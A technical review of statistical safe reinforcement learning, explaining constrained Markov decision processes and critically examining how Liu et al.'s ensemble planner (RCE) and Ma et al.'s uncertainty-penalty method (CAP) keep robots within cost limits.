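# Statistical safe reinforcement learning: methods that use learned models to find policies likely to be safe

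## The problem, and the five papers grouped as one family

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program, called the agent, observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action. The surroundings then move to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. Over many rounds, the agent shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. A bad trial in a board game only loses the game, but on a physical robot it can break the robot or hurt a bystander. Safe reinforcement learning tries to limit such damage. In its statistical branch, an algorithm uses data to estimate how much harm a given way of behaving will do, then picks one whose estimated harm stays under a limit. Because the estimates can be wrong, the chosen behaviour is likely to be safe but not certain to be.

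*Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) groups five papers of this kind into one family. The grouping is a useful starting point, but it is partly wrong, and explaining where requires a few definitions.

### Rewards, costs and a limit

*Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. A robot must cross a floor to reach a goal while avoiding several hazard areas. It senses its surroundings with LiDAR (laser ranging), but it has no formula for how its motors move it, and its only sign of a hazard is a signal it receives after entering one.

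The standard mathematical form of such a task is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of:

- a set of states (the robot's position, speed and sensor readings) and a set of actions (its motor commands);
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward for each step, here progress towards the goal;
- a cost for each step, here 1 inside a hazard and 0 elsewhere;
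- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, and a cost limit C.

A policy is the agent's rule of behaviour: for every state, it gives the probability of each action. The task is to find the policy with the largest expected total reward

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

among those whose expected total cost stays within the limit:

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ C.

The E stands for an average over all the randomness in the starting state, the transitions and the policy's choices. A policy that meets the cost condition is feasible. The discount factor γ makes later steps count for less. With γ = 0.99, a cost a hundred steps from now is multiplied by about 0.37. Some papers instead add up the undiscounted costs over an episode, which is one attempt at the task from start to finish.

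One reason to keep the cost separate from the reward, according to Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, is that nobody knows in advance how large a penalty to subtract for each hazard. If the penalty is too large, the agent hardly explores, and if it is too small, the agent drives through the hazards. Liu and colleagues add that near a hazard the reward and the penalty can pull in opposite directions, so the robot wavers at the edge. A limit, such as a maximum number of steps in hazards per episode, is easier to state. The common compromise is a Lagrangian method, which subtracts the cost from the reward but adjusts the cost's weight during training, raising it while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise.

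CMDPs are older than modern reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues trace them to work of the 1980s, some of it by Ross, and point out that when the transition probabilities are known, linear programming gives an exact solution to a small CMDP. The robot isn't given these probabilities, so it has to use experience to learn about them or work around them.

### Two ways to estimate what a policy will cost

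One way is to learn a cost value function, which takes a state and returns a single number, the total cost expected from that state onwards under a given policy. For a policy that cuts corners, the number is high near the corner of a hazard and low on open floor. The function does not predict where the robot will be next. Two related functions are the cost action-value, which also takes the next action as an input, and the cost advantage, which is the cost action-value minus the cost value. The cost advantage measures how much worse or better that action is than the policy's usual choice.

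The other way is to learn a transition model, also called a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The algorithm can then run a policy in simulation and add up the simulated costs before the robot moves. Methods that learn or receive a transition model are model-based, and all others are model-free, including those that learn a cost value function but use no transition model.

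The difference matters for safety because a model-free method learns how safe a new policy is largely by running it in the real environment. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the basic model-based alternative as a loop that finds the best policy that is feasible in the learned model, runs that policy to collect data, and refits the model to all the data so far. With a perfect model, they remark, finding safe policies without a single accident would be trivial, but models fitted to limited experience are imperfect.

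Some of the imperfection comes from lack of data. If the robot has never visited the east side of the room, its model of the east side is guesswork. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. By contrast, if the wheels slip at random one time in ten, no amount of data will make the next slip predictable. A popular way to measure epistemic uncertainty is to use an ensemble, meaning several models trained on the same task. Liu and colleagues train several neural networks, each on its own subset of the data, and use the spread of their predictions as the measure. The predictions tend to be close together where data are plentiful, and they are far apart on the east side. However, the networks can agree and all be wrong.

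To reason about how wrong a model is, one needs a distance between the predicted and the true probabilities. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have no outcome in common. Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, use the equivalent formula for a countable set of outcomes:

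TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(s) − q(s)|.

Papers in this literature use the same distance for two different purposes. Ma and colleagues measure it between the learned model and the true environment. Satija and colleagues measure it between an old policy and its successor, to limit how much behaviour changes in one update.

A small distance at each step can become a large one over an episode. Suppose the robot has a 1 in 100 chance of skidding into a hazard at every step, but its model predicts a 1 in 1,000 chance. The total variation distance between the two is only 0.009. Over 100 steps, the model predicts about a 10% chance of at least one skid, but the true chance is about 63%.

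### Three meanings of "safe"

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect seven common ways of writing down a safety constraint. Three of them cover most of what follows:

- **Expected total cost under a limit.** Averaged over episodes, the cost stays at or below C. This is the CMDP condition above.
- **Probability of violation under a limit.** The chance that an episode contains any unsafe state is at most, say, 1%.
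- **No unsafe state ever.** Every step of every episode stays within bounds, with probability 1.

A policy can meet a limit on expected cost and still violate a limit on the probability of entering a hazard. Suppose the cost limit is an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode, without discounting, and a robot avoids every hazard in 95% of episodes but gets stuck in one for 500 steps in the other 5%. Its expected cost is 0.05 × 500 = 25, so the policy is feasible. But its 5% chance of entering a hazard is five times what a 1% probability limit would allow.

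A second robot enters the edge of a hazard for exactly 20 steps in every episode. Its expected cost is 20, so it is the safer of the two by the CMDP's measure, even though its probability of entering a hazard is 100%. That ranking may be right if the hazard is wet carpet, but it is absurd if the hazard is a stairwell.

The phrase "probability of violation" also means different things in different papers. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a constraint on the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 25, the robot that clips the edge never exceeds it, while the robot that gets stuck exceeds it in 5% of episodes, so the order of the two flips again. In the same work's example of an electric car that must reach a charger before its battery runs out, total energy use is clearly the right quantity to limit. Limiting the average total would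 still be a poor fit, because a battery that suffices on average would run out for some drivers.

Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of entering an unsafe state is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. A designer who wants at most a 5% chance of entering any unsafe state can therefore limit the expected cost to 0.05 unsafe steps. But this limit also rules out many acceptable policies. The robot that gets stuck meets the 5% probability limit exactly, yet its expected cost is 25 unsafe steps, five hundred times the cost limit.

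*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) works out a special case in which the two conditions coincide. The agent incurs a cost of 1 when it enters an unsafe state, and it can incur that cost only once because it cannot leave the state. The expected number of accidents then equals the probability of an accident. Outside such cases, the choice between the conditions matters. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues list a shortcoming of their own earlier method, which handled only expected cumulative costs, although a robotics engineer would more naturally cap the probability of a collision. They note that limiting a suitably chosen expected cost can imply the probability limit, but that the two formulations are not equivalent.

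Some requirements can't be expressed as a limit on an average or a probability. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a self-driving car that must avoid collisions and a robot arm that may let go of a glass only when it stands on a stable surface. The arm isn't allowed to drop even one glass. Such constraints depend only on the current state, and a single violation can be irreversible.

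A high-probability guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random data the algorithm collects, with δ chosen in advance. Readers easily confuse this probability with the chance of an accident. If the guarantee concerns expected cost and δ is 0.05, at least 95% of possible data sets lead to a policy whose average cost is within the limit. It does not mean that 95% of episodes will be free of accidents. The robot that gets stuck could have such a guarantee, however small δ is.

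### Safe at the end, or safe throughout

All of this concerns a single policy, but a learning algorithm produces a long sequence of policies, and the agent runs many of them in the environment during training. An algorithm can therefore break the limit hundreds of times and still deliver a final policy that respects it.

Ma and colleagues report an example of this. They trained a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, under a speed limit expressed as a cost limit of 152 per episode. One method they tested was PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a Lagrangian weight to PPO, a standard model-free algorithm. After a million steps, or 1,000 episodes, its policy had an average cost of 150.7, just under the limit, but it had exceeded the limit in 108 episodes during training. Those violations may not matter for software that trains in a simulator and is then used with learning switched off, but they matter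 a great deal for a robot that learns on a factory floor.

Anderson and colleagues include the stricter demand in their definition of safe exploration. The algorithm produces policies π₀, π₁, …, π_N. The last should earn as much reward as possible, and every policy after π₀ should keep the probability of unsafe behaviour below a bound δ. They exempt π₀ because the agent initially knows nothing about its environment. Any agent with no prior knowledge and no safe policy to start from has to choose its first actions without knowing which are safe.

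Few methods provably meet the stricter demand that the constraint hold throughout learning. Satija and colleagues object that two earlier algorithms, Reward Constrained Policy Optimization and Primal Dual Policy Optimization, guarantee the constraint only for the final policy. Mestres and colleagues (2026) similarly say that a wider group of methods generally does not guarantee the constraint throughout learning. This group includes Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an influential 2017 algorithm by Achiam and colleagues.

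### The family, as Anderson and colleagues describe it

Anderson and colleagues sort safe reinforcement learning methods by the kind of guarantee they give. Worst-case methods prove that a policy can never reach an unsafe state, which requires a description of the environment in advance. Statistical methods bound the probability of a violation. Anderson and colleagues cite about a dozen statistical papers. The first group of six consists of the CPO paper and the five covered here, whose first authors are Liu, Yang, Ma, Satija and Zhang (the last cited as "Zhang et al. 2020"). They write that the methods in this group "maintain an environment model" and then use statistical techniques to produce a policy that is likely to be safe with respect to that model.

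They name two ways this can end in an accident. First, the policy may be unsafe even by the model's own predictions. For instance, an algorithm may check only that the average predicted cost is low, while some predicted paths still run through a hazard. Second, the model may be wrong, as with the robot whose model underestimated the chance of a skid by a factor of ten. A policy can then pass every check in simulation and still fail on the real floor. Ma and colleagues make this second point formally. A policy that stays within the cost limit in the learned model may exceed it in the real environment, because the calculation leaves out the model's error.

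The distinction is useful because the two failures need different repairs. More data can improve a wrong model, but a lax check of the policy against the model has to be made stricter. Anderson and colleagues address the lax check with their algorithm, SPICE, which adds a shield that replaces any proposed action that is unsafe according to the model. They also count SPICE as a statistical method, because its model is learned from data and can be wrong. They report far fewer violations in their experiments, but the comparison included none of the five papers' methods. They tried the algorithm of Liu and colleagues but left it out because it completed only 162 episodes on average in two days.

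### What the five papers learn

The description is imprecise because only two of the five papers use a transition model of the environment. Liu and colleagues learn one, together with a classifier that labels states as safe or unsafe. Ma and colleagues also learn one, and raise the predicted cost where the model is uncertain. The other three papers use model-free methods.

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm called PCPO. In each round, it runs the current policy, stores the resulting trajectories, computes from them how reward and cost would change with the policy, updates the policy and then empties the store. No step predicts a next state. The term "state transition model" in the paper may have misled a quick reader, but it refers to the environment's true transition probabilities, which the algorithm never estimates.

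Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, FOCOPS, trains a policy network and two value networks, one for reward and one for cost. Ma and colleagues use FOCOPS as a point of comparison and describe it as model-free. Satija and colleagues say their own method builds on any model-free algorithm of a certain common type. Their method learns a forward value function, which estimates future cost, and a backward one, which estimates the cost the agent has accumulated so far.

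"Zhang et al. 2020" could refer to either of two papers. Anderson and colleagues mean FOCOPS, since their bibliography lists Yiming Zhang, Quan Vuong and Keith Ross. The other paper is *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020), by J. Zhang, Cheung, Finn, Levine and Jayaraman. Its algorithm, CARL, is model-based and would also have fit the description well. Ma and colleagues list both papers in their bibliography, and they cite "Zhang et al. 2020" for the idea of uncertainty penalties in one place and for FOCOPS in another.

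| Paper | Transition model? | What it learns from data |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | An ensemble of transition models; a classifier for unsafe states |
| Ma and colleagues | Yes | A transition model with a measure of its uncertainty; a weight on that uncertainty |
| Yang and colleagues (PCPO) | No | A policy; estimates of cumulative reward and cost from the current policy's trajectories |
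| Zhang and colleagues (FOCOPS) | No | A policy; a reward value function and a cost value function |
| Satija and colleagues | No | A policy; forward and backward cost value functions |

Anderson and colleagues partly recognise this. In their introduction they describe CPO and the method of Yang and colleagues as relying on a learned advantage function over the constraints. In their experiments they call CPO model-free and the method of Liu and colleagues model-based. But in their survey of related work they describe all of these methods as maintaining an environment model. Perhaps they meant "environment model" loosely, to cover any learned quantity that bears on safety. That reading makes the sentence defensible, but it obscures the difference between predicting where the robot will go and predicting how unsafe its behaviour will be.

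The claim that these methods bound the probability of a violation also needs correcting. All five papers state the problem as a CMDP with a limit on expected total cost, and the robot that gets stuck shows that this is different from limiting the probability of a violation. Liu and colleagues go further in practice, using a planner that looks for action sequences with no predicted violation at all. The difference is smaller than it looks because Anderson and colleagues define their own bound, δ, for a state drawn from those that the policy visits, so in effect it limits the share of time spent in unsafe states. In episodes of 1,000 steps, the robot that gets stuck spends 2.5% of its time in hazards on average, so it would satisfy a δ of 3% even though it has an accident in one episode out of twenty.

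With the grouping corrected, the two sources of error need rewording for the three model-free papers, which have no transition model that could be inaccurate. Their estimates of cumulative cost can still be inaccurate. Yang and colleagues, for example, judge a new policy by its actions in the states that the old policy visited. The estimate will be close if the update is small, because the new policy will visit much the same states, but a large update may take the robot into parts of the room where nobody has measured costs.

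## Liu et al. 2020: planning against the worst member of a model ensemble

Liu and colleagues wrote one of the two papers in the family that learn a transition model. To handle model error, the robot keeps several models of how it moves and rejects a plan if any of them predicts an accident. Before each action, it uses these models to search for a good plan, then carries out only the plan's first action. It has no policy network, and *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) classes algorithms that learn no explicit policy as planning methods. The search modifies an older optimisation technique, the cross-entropy method, and Liu and colleagues call their version the robust cross-entropy method (RCE).

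### The models and the classifier

The ensemble that predicts the next state has four neural networks for a simple robot and five for a more complicated one. Each network learns from a different 80% of the data.

A separate classifier labels states as safe (0) or unsafe (1). Unsafe states are rare. If 2% of the recorded states are unsafe, a classifier that labels every state safe is right 98% of the time but misses every unsafe state. Liu and colleagues therefore store safe and unsafe data in two buffers and cap the ratio of safe to unsafe examples used in training. Their classifier consists of 400 small decision trees built one after another with LightGBM, each correcting the errors of those before it.

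### How the planner searches

The outer loop is model predictive control. At every step, the robot observes its state, looks for the sequence of eight actions with the highest predicted reward, and carries out only the first. Because each new plan starts from a real observation, prediction errors don't build up over a whole episode. Between episodes, the robot retrains its models on all the data so far.

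Actions are continuous, so the planner can't try every sequence. The ordinary cross-entropy method guesses and refines:

1. Draw a few hundred action sequences at random from a normal distribution (a bell curve).
2. Simulate each sequence in the model and score it.
3. Keep the few best, known as the elites.
4. Set the distribution's mean and spread to those of the elites, and repeat.

After several rounds the samples cluster around a good plan. Liu and colleagues draw 500 sequences per round, keep 12 elites, and stop after about eight rounds, or earlier if the elites are nearly identical.

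This procedure does not account for safety. The obvious fix is to subtract a large penalty λ from a plan's score for every predicted unsafe step, and Liu and colleagues built this version for comparison. RCE instead changes how the planner scores plans and picks the elites.

### The worst-case rule

Every network simulates a plan separately and feeds its own predictions back into itself, so four networks produce four imagined paths. Write B for the number of networks and sᵇₜ for the state that network b predicts at step t. The two scores of a plan are

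predicted reward = Σₜ γᵗ · (1/B) Σ_b r(sᵇₜ₊₁)

predicted cost = Σₜ βᵗ · max_b c(sᵇₜ₊₁)

where r is the reward, c is the classifier's 0 or 1, and the discount factors are γ = 0.98 and β = 0.4. The reward is an average over the networks, but the cost at each step is the worst that any network predicts. If one path out of four touches a hazard at the third step, the plan bears the full cost for that step.

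The planner then picks the elites in one of two ways:

- If at least one sampled plan has no predicted violation, it discards all the plans that have one. The elites are the safe plans with the highest reward, even if there are fewer than 12.
- If every sampled plan has a predicted violation, the elites are the 12 plans with the lowest predicted cost, whatever their reward.

Wen and Topcu (2018) had used a similar rule in *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method limits the expected cost and searches over policy parameters, whereas Liu and colleagues limit the maximum cost and search over action sequences.

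An invented example shows how this differs from a penalty. A hazard lies between the robot and its goal, and each plan specifies only the angle by which the robot veers left. The planner uses three models to evaluate six plans and keeps up to four elites. The penalty is 10.

| Plan | Angle | Average reward | Models that predict a violation | Worst-case cost | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
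| A | 0° | 10 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 5° | 9 | 3 of 3 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 10° | 8 | 2 of 3 | 1 | −2 |
| D | 15° | 7 | 1 of 3 | 1 | −3 |
| E | 25° | 5 | None | 0 | 5 |
| F | 30° | 4 | None | 0 | 4 |

The penalty method must keep four plans, but only two are safe, so it keeps E, F, A and B. Their mean angle is 15°, the same as plan D's, and their standard deviation is about 13°. If plans become safe at 20°, about 65% of the next round's samples will be unsafe, barely below the four in six it started with. RCE keeps only E and F. Its next samples centre on 27.5° with a standard deviation of 2.5°, and about one in 700 is unsafe. RCE drops plan D because it takes the maximum over the three models. A majority vote would keep D, since two of the models predict that it is safe.

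Liu and colleagues attribute their results to this drift towards unsafe plans. The explanation is incomplete, because plan E has the best penalised score of all six. According to the paper's appendix, both planners return the best plan found so far, so the penalty version would also choose E here. It would return an unsafe plan if its search never found a safe one, or if the penalty were too small to outweigh the reward for cutting through the hazard. Liu and colleagues describe λ only as large, so it is hard to tell which happened in their experiments.

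### The Safety Gym experiments

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated robot tasks for testing whether agents respect safety constraints while they learn. In the Goal task, the robot drives to a circle on the floor, which then moves to a new random place. On the way it should avoid hazards (circular danger zones) and vases (fragile blocks). By default, the cost signal is 1 for each unsafe step. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) explains that the layout changes at the start of every episode so that an agent can't memorise a route. The Point robot has one control for turning and another for driving, while the Car has to coordinate two wheels for both. Level 1 has some hazards and a vase that carries no penalty, and level 2 has more hazards and vases.

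Reward and safety conflict in these tasks. Ray and colleagues compared constrained methods with an unconstrained PPO agent, averaging the results over 18 tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian had only about 2% of PPO's cost in excess of the limit, but it earned only a third of PPO's reward. CPO earned 78% of the reward and had 59% of the excess cost.

Liu and colleagues tested RCE on the Goal task with both robots at both levels, running each experiment with three random seeds. Besides the penalty version, they tried random shooting, which draws 5,000 plans without any refinement and also uses the penalty. They counted unsafe steps during the first 10,000 steps of training, averaged over the runs:

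| Task | RCE | Cross-entropy method with penalty | Random shooting with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point Goal 2 | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car Goal 1 | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car Goal 2 | 96 | 578 | 509 |

RCE had the fewest violations on every task. The penalty version had more than ten times as many at level 1, but only six times as many on Car Goal 2 and three times as many on Point Goal 2, where RCE's robot was still in violation on 2.3% of its steps. Three runs are too few to estimate these ratios precisely.

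The safer planner earned slightly less reward, which Liu and colleagues find reasonable because the fastest route ignores the hazards. They call RCE the best method because they compare costs first and consider reward only if the costs are equal. Ray and colleagues don't put cost first when both agents respect the limit. They count one agent as better only if it at least matches the other on both reward and cost and beats it on one of them.

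Liu and colleagues make two slips when comparing the planners with model-free methods. On Point Goal 1, the planners converged after 5,000 steps of random driving and 5,000 steps of training, while TRPO-Lagrangian took 4 million steps. They call this 40 times more sample-efficient, but the ratio is 400. They also leave the model-free methods out of the violation table, saying their counts are "several orders of magnitude larger". That can't be true of the first 10,000 steps on Point Goal 2, where a robot that was unsafe at every step would have only 43 times as many violations as RCE. The remark presumably refers to whole training runs.

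Part of the factor of 400 may also come from easier inputs, if the model-free methods had to use Safety Gym's default readings. Liu and colleagues replaced the default simulated LiDAR readings with the relative coordinates of the objects, which are easier for a transition model to predict, and removed some noisy sensors. They also changed the model of the Car, according to the paper's code page, *Constrained Model-based RL with Robust Cross Entropy Method* by liuzuxin. The comparison with the penalty version is cleaner because both planners used the same learned models, although the penalty version discounted costs by a factor of 0.98 per step.

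None of this protects the robot while it collects its first data, because the classifier needs examples of violations and the robot gets them by driving at random. Liu and colleagues accept that early violations are inevitable. They have in mind cases where the harm is tolerable, such as a picking robot bruising some tomatoes, or where the robot trains in a simulator or on records of past accidents.

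### How much the maximum contributes

Liu and colleagues did not test RCE with an averaged cost, so their experiments can't separate the effect of the maximum from that of discarding unsafe plans. *Model-based Algorithms*, a later documentation page for the OmniSafe software library, comes closer by comparing a planner that takes the maximum cost over its simulated paths with one that takes the average. Both had a cost limit of 1 per episode. After a million steps, the cost on Point Goal 1 was 2.46 with the maximum and 1.87 with the average, and on Car Goal 1 it was 1.02 and 1.03. Given the variation between runs, these differences are too small to favor either planner. A planner with no constraint had costs of 49 and 61, so nearly all of the improvement came from filtering plans by predicted cost, with no visible benefit from using the maximum.

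The low limit probably explains the tie. The averaging planner in OmniSafe (2023) scales the predicted cost up to an episode of 1,000 steps. For example, with four paths and an eight-step horizon, one unsafe step on one path averages to 0.25 unsafe steps per eight, or about 31 per episode. That is far above the limit of 1, so the averaging planner also rejects a plan if any path touches a hazard. With a looser limit, the two rules would reject different plans.

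OmniSafe's worst-case planner also differs from the original RCE planner. It falls back on the lowest-cost plans whenever there are fewer safe plans than elites, whereas RCE does so only when there are no safe plans. In the example above, OmniSafe's planner would fill the two spare places with unsafe plans, as the penalty method does.

### What the check can miss

Liu and colleagues do not prove a bound on violations. Wen and Topcu gave conditions under which their version converges, but the worst-case rule has no such analysis. The rule largely prevents one of the two errors that Anderson and colleagues name, a policy that is unsafe even according to the model's predictions, because the robot follows such a plan only when its search finds nothing better. The rule protects against a wrong model only if at least one network predicts the danger.

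Sometimes none of the imagined paths reveals a danger. The same classifier checks them all, so if it mistakes a hazard for open floor, every path through that hazard is judged safe. The method can also miss chance events, because Liu and colleagues assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Suppose the robot's wheels slip one time in ten. A network that minimises squared error learns to predict the average of slipping and gripping. All four networks learn roughly the same average, so none of the imagined paths contains a full slip.

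The planner's search makes this problem worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that an agent which maximises predicted reward can find and exploit its model's blind spots. RCE considers up to 4,000 plans per decision and picks the one with the highest predicted reward among those that pass the check. A plan that takes a shortcut through a hazard the models have missed is likely to rank near the top.

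Eight steps is also a short horizon. A robot that needs ten steps to brake can pass every check until it is too late to avoid a collision. It then has only unsafe plans to choose from, and the planner ranks them by total cost, discounted by a factor of 0.4 per step. A violation at the first step has a cost of 1, and one at the eighth has a cost of 0.0016. The planner therefore prefers a plan that is safe for one step and unsafe for the next seven, with a total cost of 0.67, to a plan that is unsafe only at the first step, with a total cost of 1. Replanning may still find a way out, but the rule favors postponing harm over reducing it. Liu and colleagues suggest measuring risk over longer horizons as future work.

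Finally, the method is slow. With 500 plans, eight rounds, eight steps and four networks, a single decision can take 128,000 predictions of the next state, and the classifier must label each one. This may be why RCE needed about 18 minutes per episode when Anderson and colleagues tried it.

### Do ensembles disagree where they are wrong?

Even an ideal ensemble of four networks would miss some dangers. If the real path behaves like another draw from the same distribution as the four predicted paths, each of the five is equally likely to pass closest to a hazard, so the robot comes closer than all four predictions one time in five. This happens more often if the predictions are too similar. The rate approaches one in two as they converge, if the real path is as likely to pass closer to the hazard than predicted as farther from it.

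Recent measurements suggest that ensembles do agree too closely. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested ensembles trained on recordings of a four-legged robot. The members tended to disagree more where their errors were larger. In a published five-member ensemble, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90 over 100-step forecasts, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But the disagreement was too small for the size of the errors. With an accurate spread, about 68% of errors would fall within one standard deviation, whereas only 16% did at the first step and 4.6% over 100 steps.

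The design of that ensemble made things worse. Its members shared most of their network and all continued from their average prediction after each step, whereas Liu and colleagues' networks are separate and each continues from its own prediction. In Singh's closest equivalent to this design, five separately trained models reached 60% over 100 steps on four test trajectories, and three such models reached 48% on a larger set of 20. Liu and colleagues' design is therefore better, but probably still overconfident. Singh studied one robot with one gait and trained no policy, so it is unknown how many accidents the overconfidence would cause.

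If the spread of an ensemble's predictions ranks its errors correctly but is too small, multiplying the spread by some factor helps. Ma and colleagues put an adjustable weight on uncertainty for a similar purpose. In RCE, the only thing to adjust is the number of networks.

No factor can help where disagreement does not track error at all. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which also uses an ensemble, states the usual assumption that the members agree within the training data and disagree outside it. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested this assumption on models that predict from images. Disagreement tracked prediction error fairly well under behaviour like that in the training data, with a correlation of 0.678. Under random actions the correlation was 0.027, too close to zero to establish any link. RCE could have the same problem because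 it samples its plans at random, although the training data for Liu and colleagues' robot include some random driving.

A change in the environment is even harder to detect. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) trained three image-based models of a robot pushing a block, then made the floor slippery. The prediction error almost tripled, but disagreement between the models fell by 23%. A change in lighting, which did not affect the block's motion, raised disagreement by 13%. The only clue to the new friction was how the block moved from one frame to the next, and the models had learned to ignore this, so the new friction did not make their predictions diverge.

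Khan and Šiljak's reasoning also seems to apply to models that work from a short list of measurements, such as Liu and colleagues', though Khan and Šiljak do not extend their finding to such models. Liu and colleagues' four networks take only the current state and action as input, and neither input shows that the floor has become slippery. All four networks would keep predicting the old motion until the robot had retrained them.

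Calibration also matters most in rare, safety-critical cases, where it is hardest to measure. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that good calibration on average does not guarantee good calibration in these cases. *SEVI* (2026) reports that, on a real robot inserting a USB plug, an evidential model, which learns to output its own uncertainty, was better calibrated than an ensemble. A signal that takes less computation is the gap between the last prediction and what then happened. In Khan and Šiljak's experiment, this gap doubled on the slippery floor. Liu and colleagues' robot already observes the result of every action, so it could make the same comparison with almost no extra computation, but only after the first slip.

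## Ma et al. 2021: adding model uncertainty to predicted cost

Ma and colleagues wrote the other paper in the family that learns a transition model. Like Liu and colleagues, they assume that the model is wrong in places and try to keep the robot away from those places. They add a penalty to the predicted cost of every action, with a larger penalty where the model is less certain, rather than looking for the worst prediction in an ensemble. The penalty barely changes the predicted cost of a route over well-explored floor, but it greatly raises the predicted cost of a route through the unexplored east side of the room, which may then exceed the limit even if the model predicts no hazard there.

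Ma et al. call the method conservative and adaptive penalty, or CAP. The conservative part is the penalty added to the predicted cost, for which they prove a guarantee in environments with finitely many states. The adaptive part multiplies the penalty by a factor that rises and falls with the costs the robot actually incurs. The penalty that the guarantee requires is so large that no policy could meet the cost limit in their smallest experiment, so they run the version with the multiplier, which the guarantee does not cover.

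### How far the true cost can exceed the predicted cost

The guarantee relies on a simulation lemma, which bounds the gap between a policy's true cost and its predicted cost, given the model's error at each step. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces the original lemma to Kearns and Singh's 2002 work on exploration. Ma and colleagues adapt theirs from *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020), which used it for rewards. The MOPO algorithm learns from a fixed data set and subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever its model is uncertain.

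T denotes the true transition probabilities and T̂ the learned ones. For a given policy, J is the true expected total cost, Ĵ is the cost the model predicts, and V is the cost value function for the real environment.

If the robot spends its first k steps in the simulation and the rest in reality, its expected cost is J when k = 0 and approaches Ĵ as k grows. The gap between J and Ĵ is therefore the sum of the changes in expected cost each time k increases by one.

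Two neighbouring mixtures differ in a single transition. Both follow the model for k steps, which brings the robot to some state s and action a. One then takes the next step in reality and the other takes it in the model, and afterwards both continue in reality. From the next state s′ onwards, the expected cost is V(s′) in both cases. So the gap depends only on

G(s, a) = (average of V(s′) under T) − (average of V(s′) under T̂),

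and adding up the gaps, with their discounts, gives

J − Ĵ = γ · Ê[G(s₀, a₀) + γG(s₁, a₁) + γ²G(s₂, a₂) + …].

Ê is an average over the paths that the model predicts. The equation is exact, and it counts the model's errors only along those paths.

The algorithm can't compute G, because it knows neither T nor V. But if each step costs between 0 and 1, V lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). The averages of such a function under two distributions differ by at most 1/(1 − γ) times their total variation distance. Write d(s, a) for the distance between T and T̂ at a state and action, and β for 1/(1 − γ). Then

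J ≤ Ĵ + γβ · Ê[d(s₀, a₀) + γd(s₁, a₁) + γ²d(s₂, a₂) + …].

The true cost exceeds the predicted cost by at most a constant times the model's error along the predicted path. If the algorithm has a function u(s, a) that is never smaller than the error d(s, a), it can add γβu(s, a) to the cost of every step. Any policy that stays within the cost limit in the model with these higher costs also stays within it in reality.

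In the robot example, the model predicts a skid once in 1,000 steps, but the true rate is once in 100. If the robot starts on safe floor, a skid carries it into a hazard it can never leave, and γ is 0.99, the model predicts a total cost of 9.0, while the true total is 49.7. With a limit of 25, the policy would pass a check against the model but exceed the limit in reality. The lemma adds 81.1 to the prediction to account for the model's error of 0.009 on the safe floor. This brings the total to 90.1, well over the limit, so the algorithm rejects the policy. The lemma overestimates the cost because it assumes that a wrong transition can raise the future cost by the full 100. Here a skid raises it by only about 50, since a robot still on safe floor will probably skid later anyway.

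Ma and colleagues' proof has two errors at this point. It uses the model's own value function instead of the true one in the second average, and it omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ). As printed, the equation gives a gap of 37.1 for the skidding robot, but the actual gap is 40.7. The next step also fails with different functions in the two averages, because total variation distance only bounds the difference between two averages of the same function. Yu and colleagues use the true value function in both places, and with that correction the lemma holds as Ma and colleagues state it.

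The lemma covers only errors in the transitions and assumes that the algorithm already knows the cost of every state and action. If a robot has to learn what counts as a hazard, the bound needs another term for errors in the predicted cost. The version that Lobel and Parr discuss includes such a term for rewards, where an error of ε at each step adds at most ε/(1 − γ) to the total error.

### A penalty that shrinks with experience

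In an environment with finitely many states, a simple model is a table of frequencies. If the robot has driven forward from a certain square 50 times and slipped sideways in 10 of them, the model gives slipping a probability of 0.2. The more often the robot has tried an action in a state, the closer the frequencies tend to be to the truth. Ma and colleagues turn this into the penalty

u(s, a) = √( |S| / (8 n(s, a)) · ln(4|S||A| / δ) ),

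where |S| is the number of states, |A| is the number of actions and n(s, a) counts the times the robot has taken action a in state s. Four times as many visits halve the penalty. Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, every policy that is feasible in the model with inflated costs is also feasible in the real environment.

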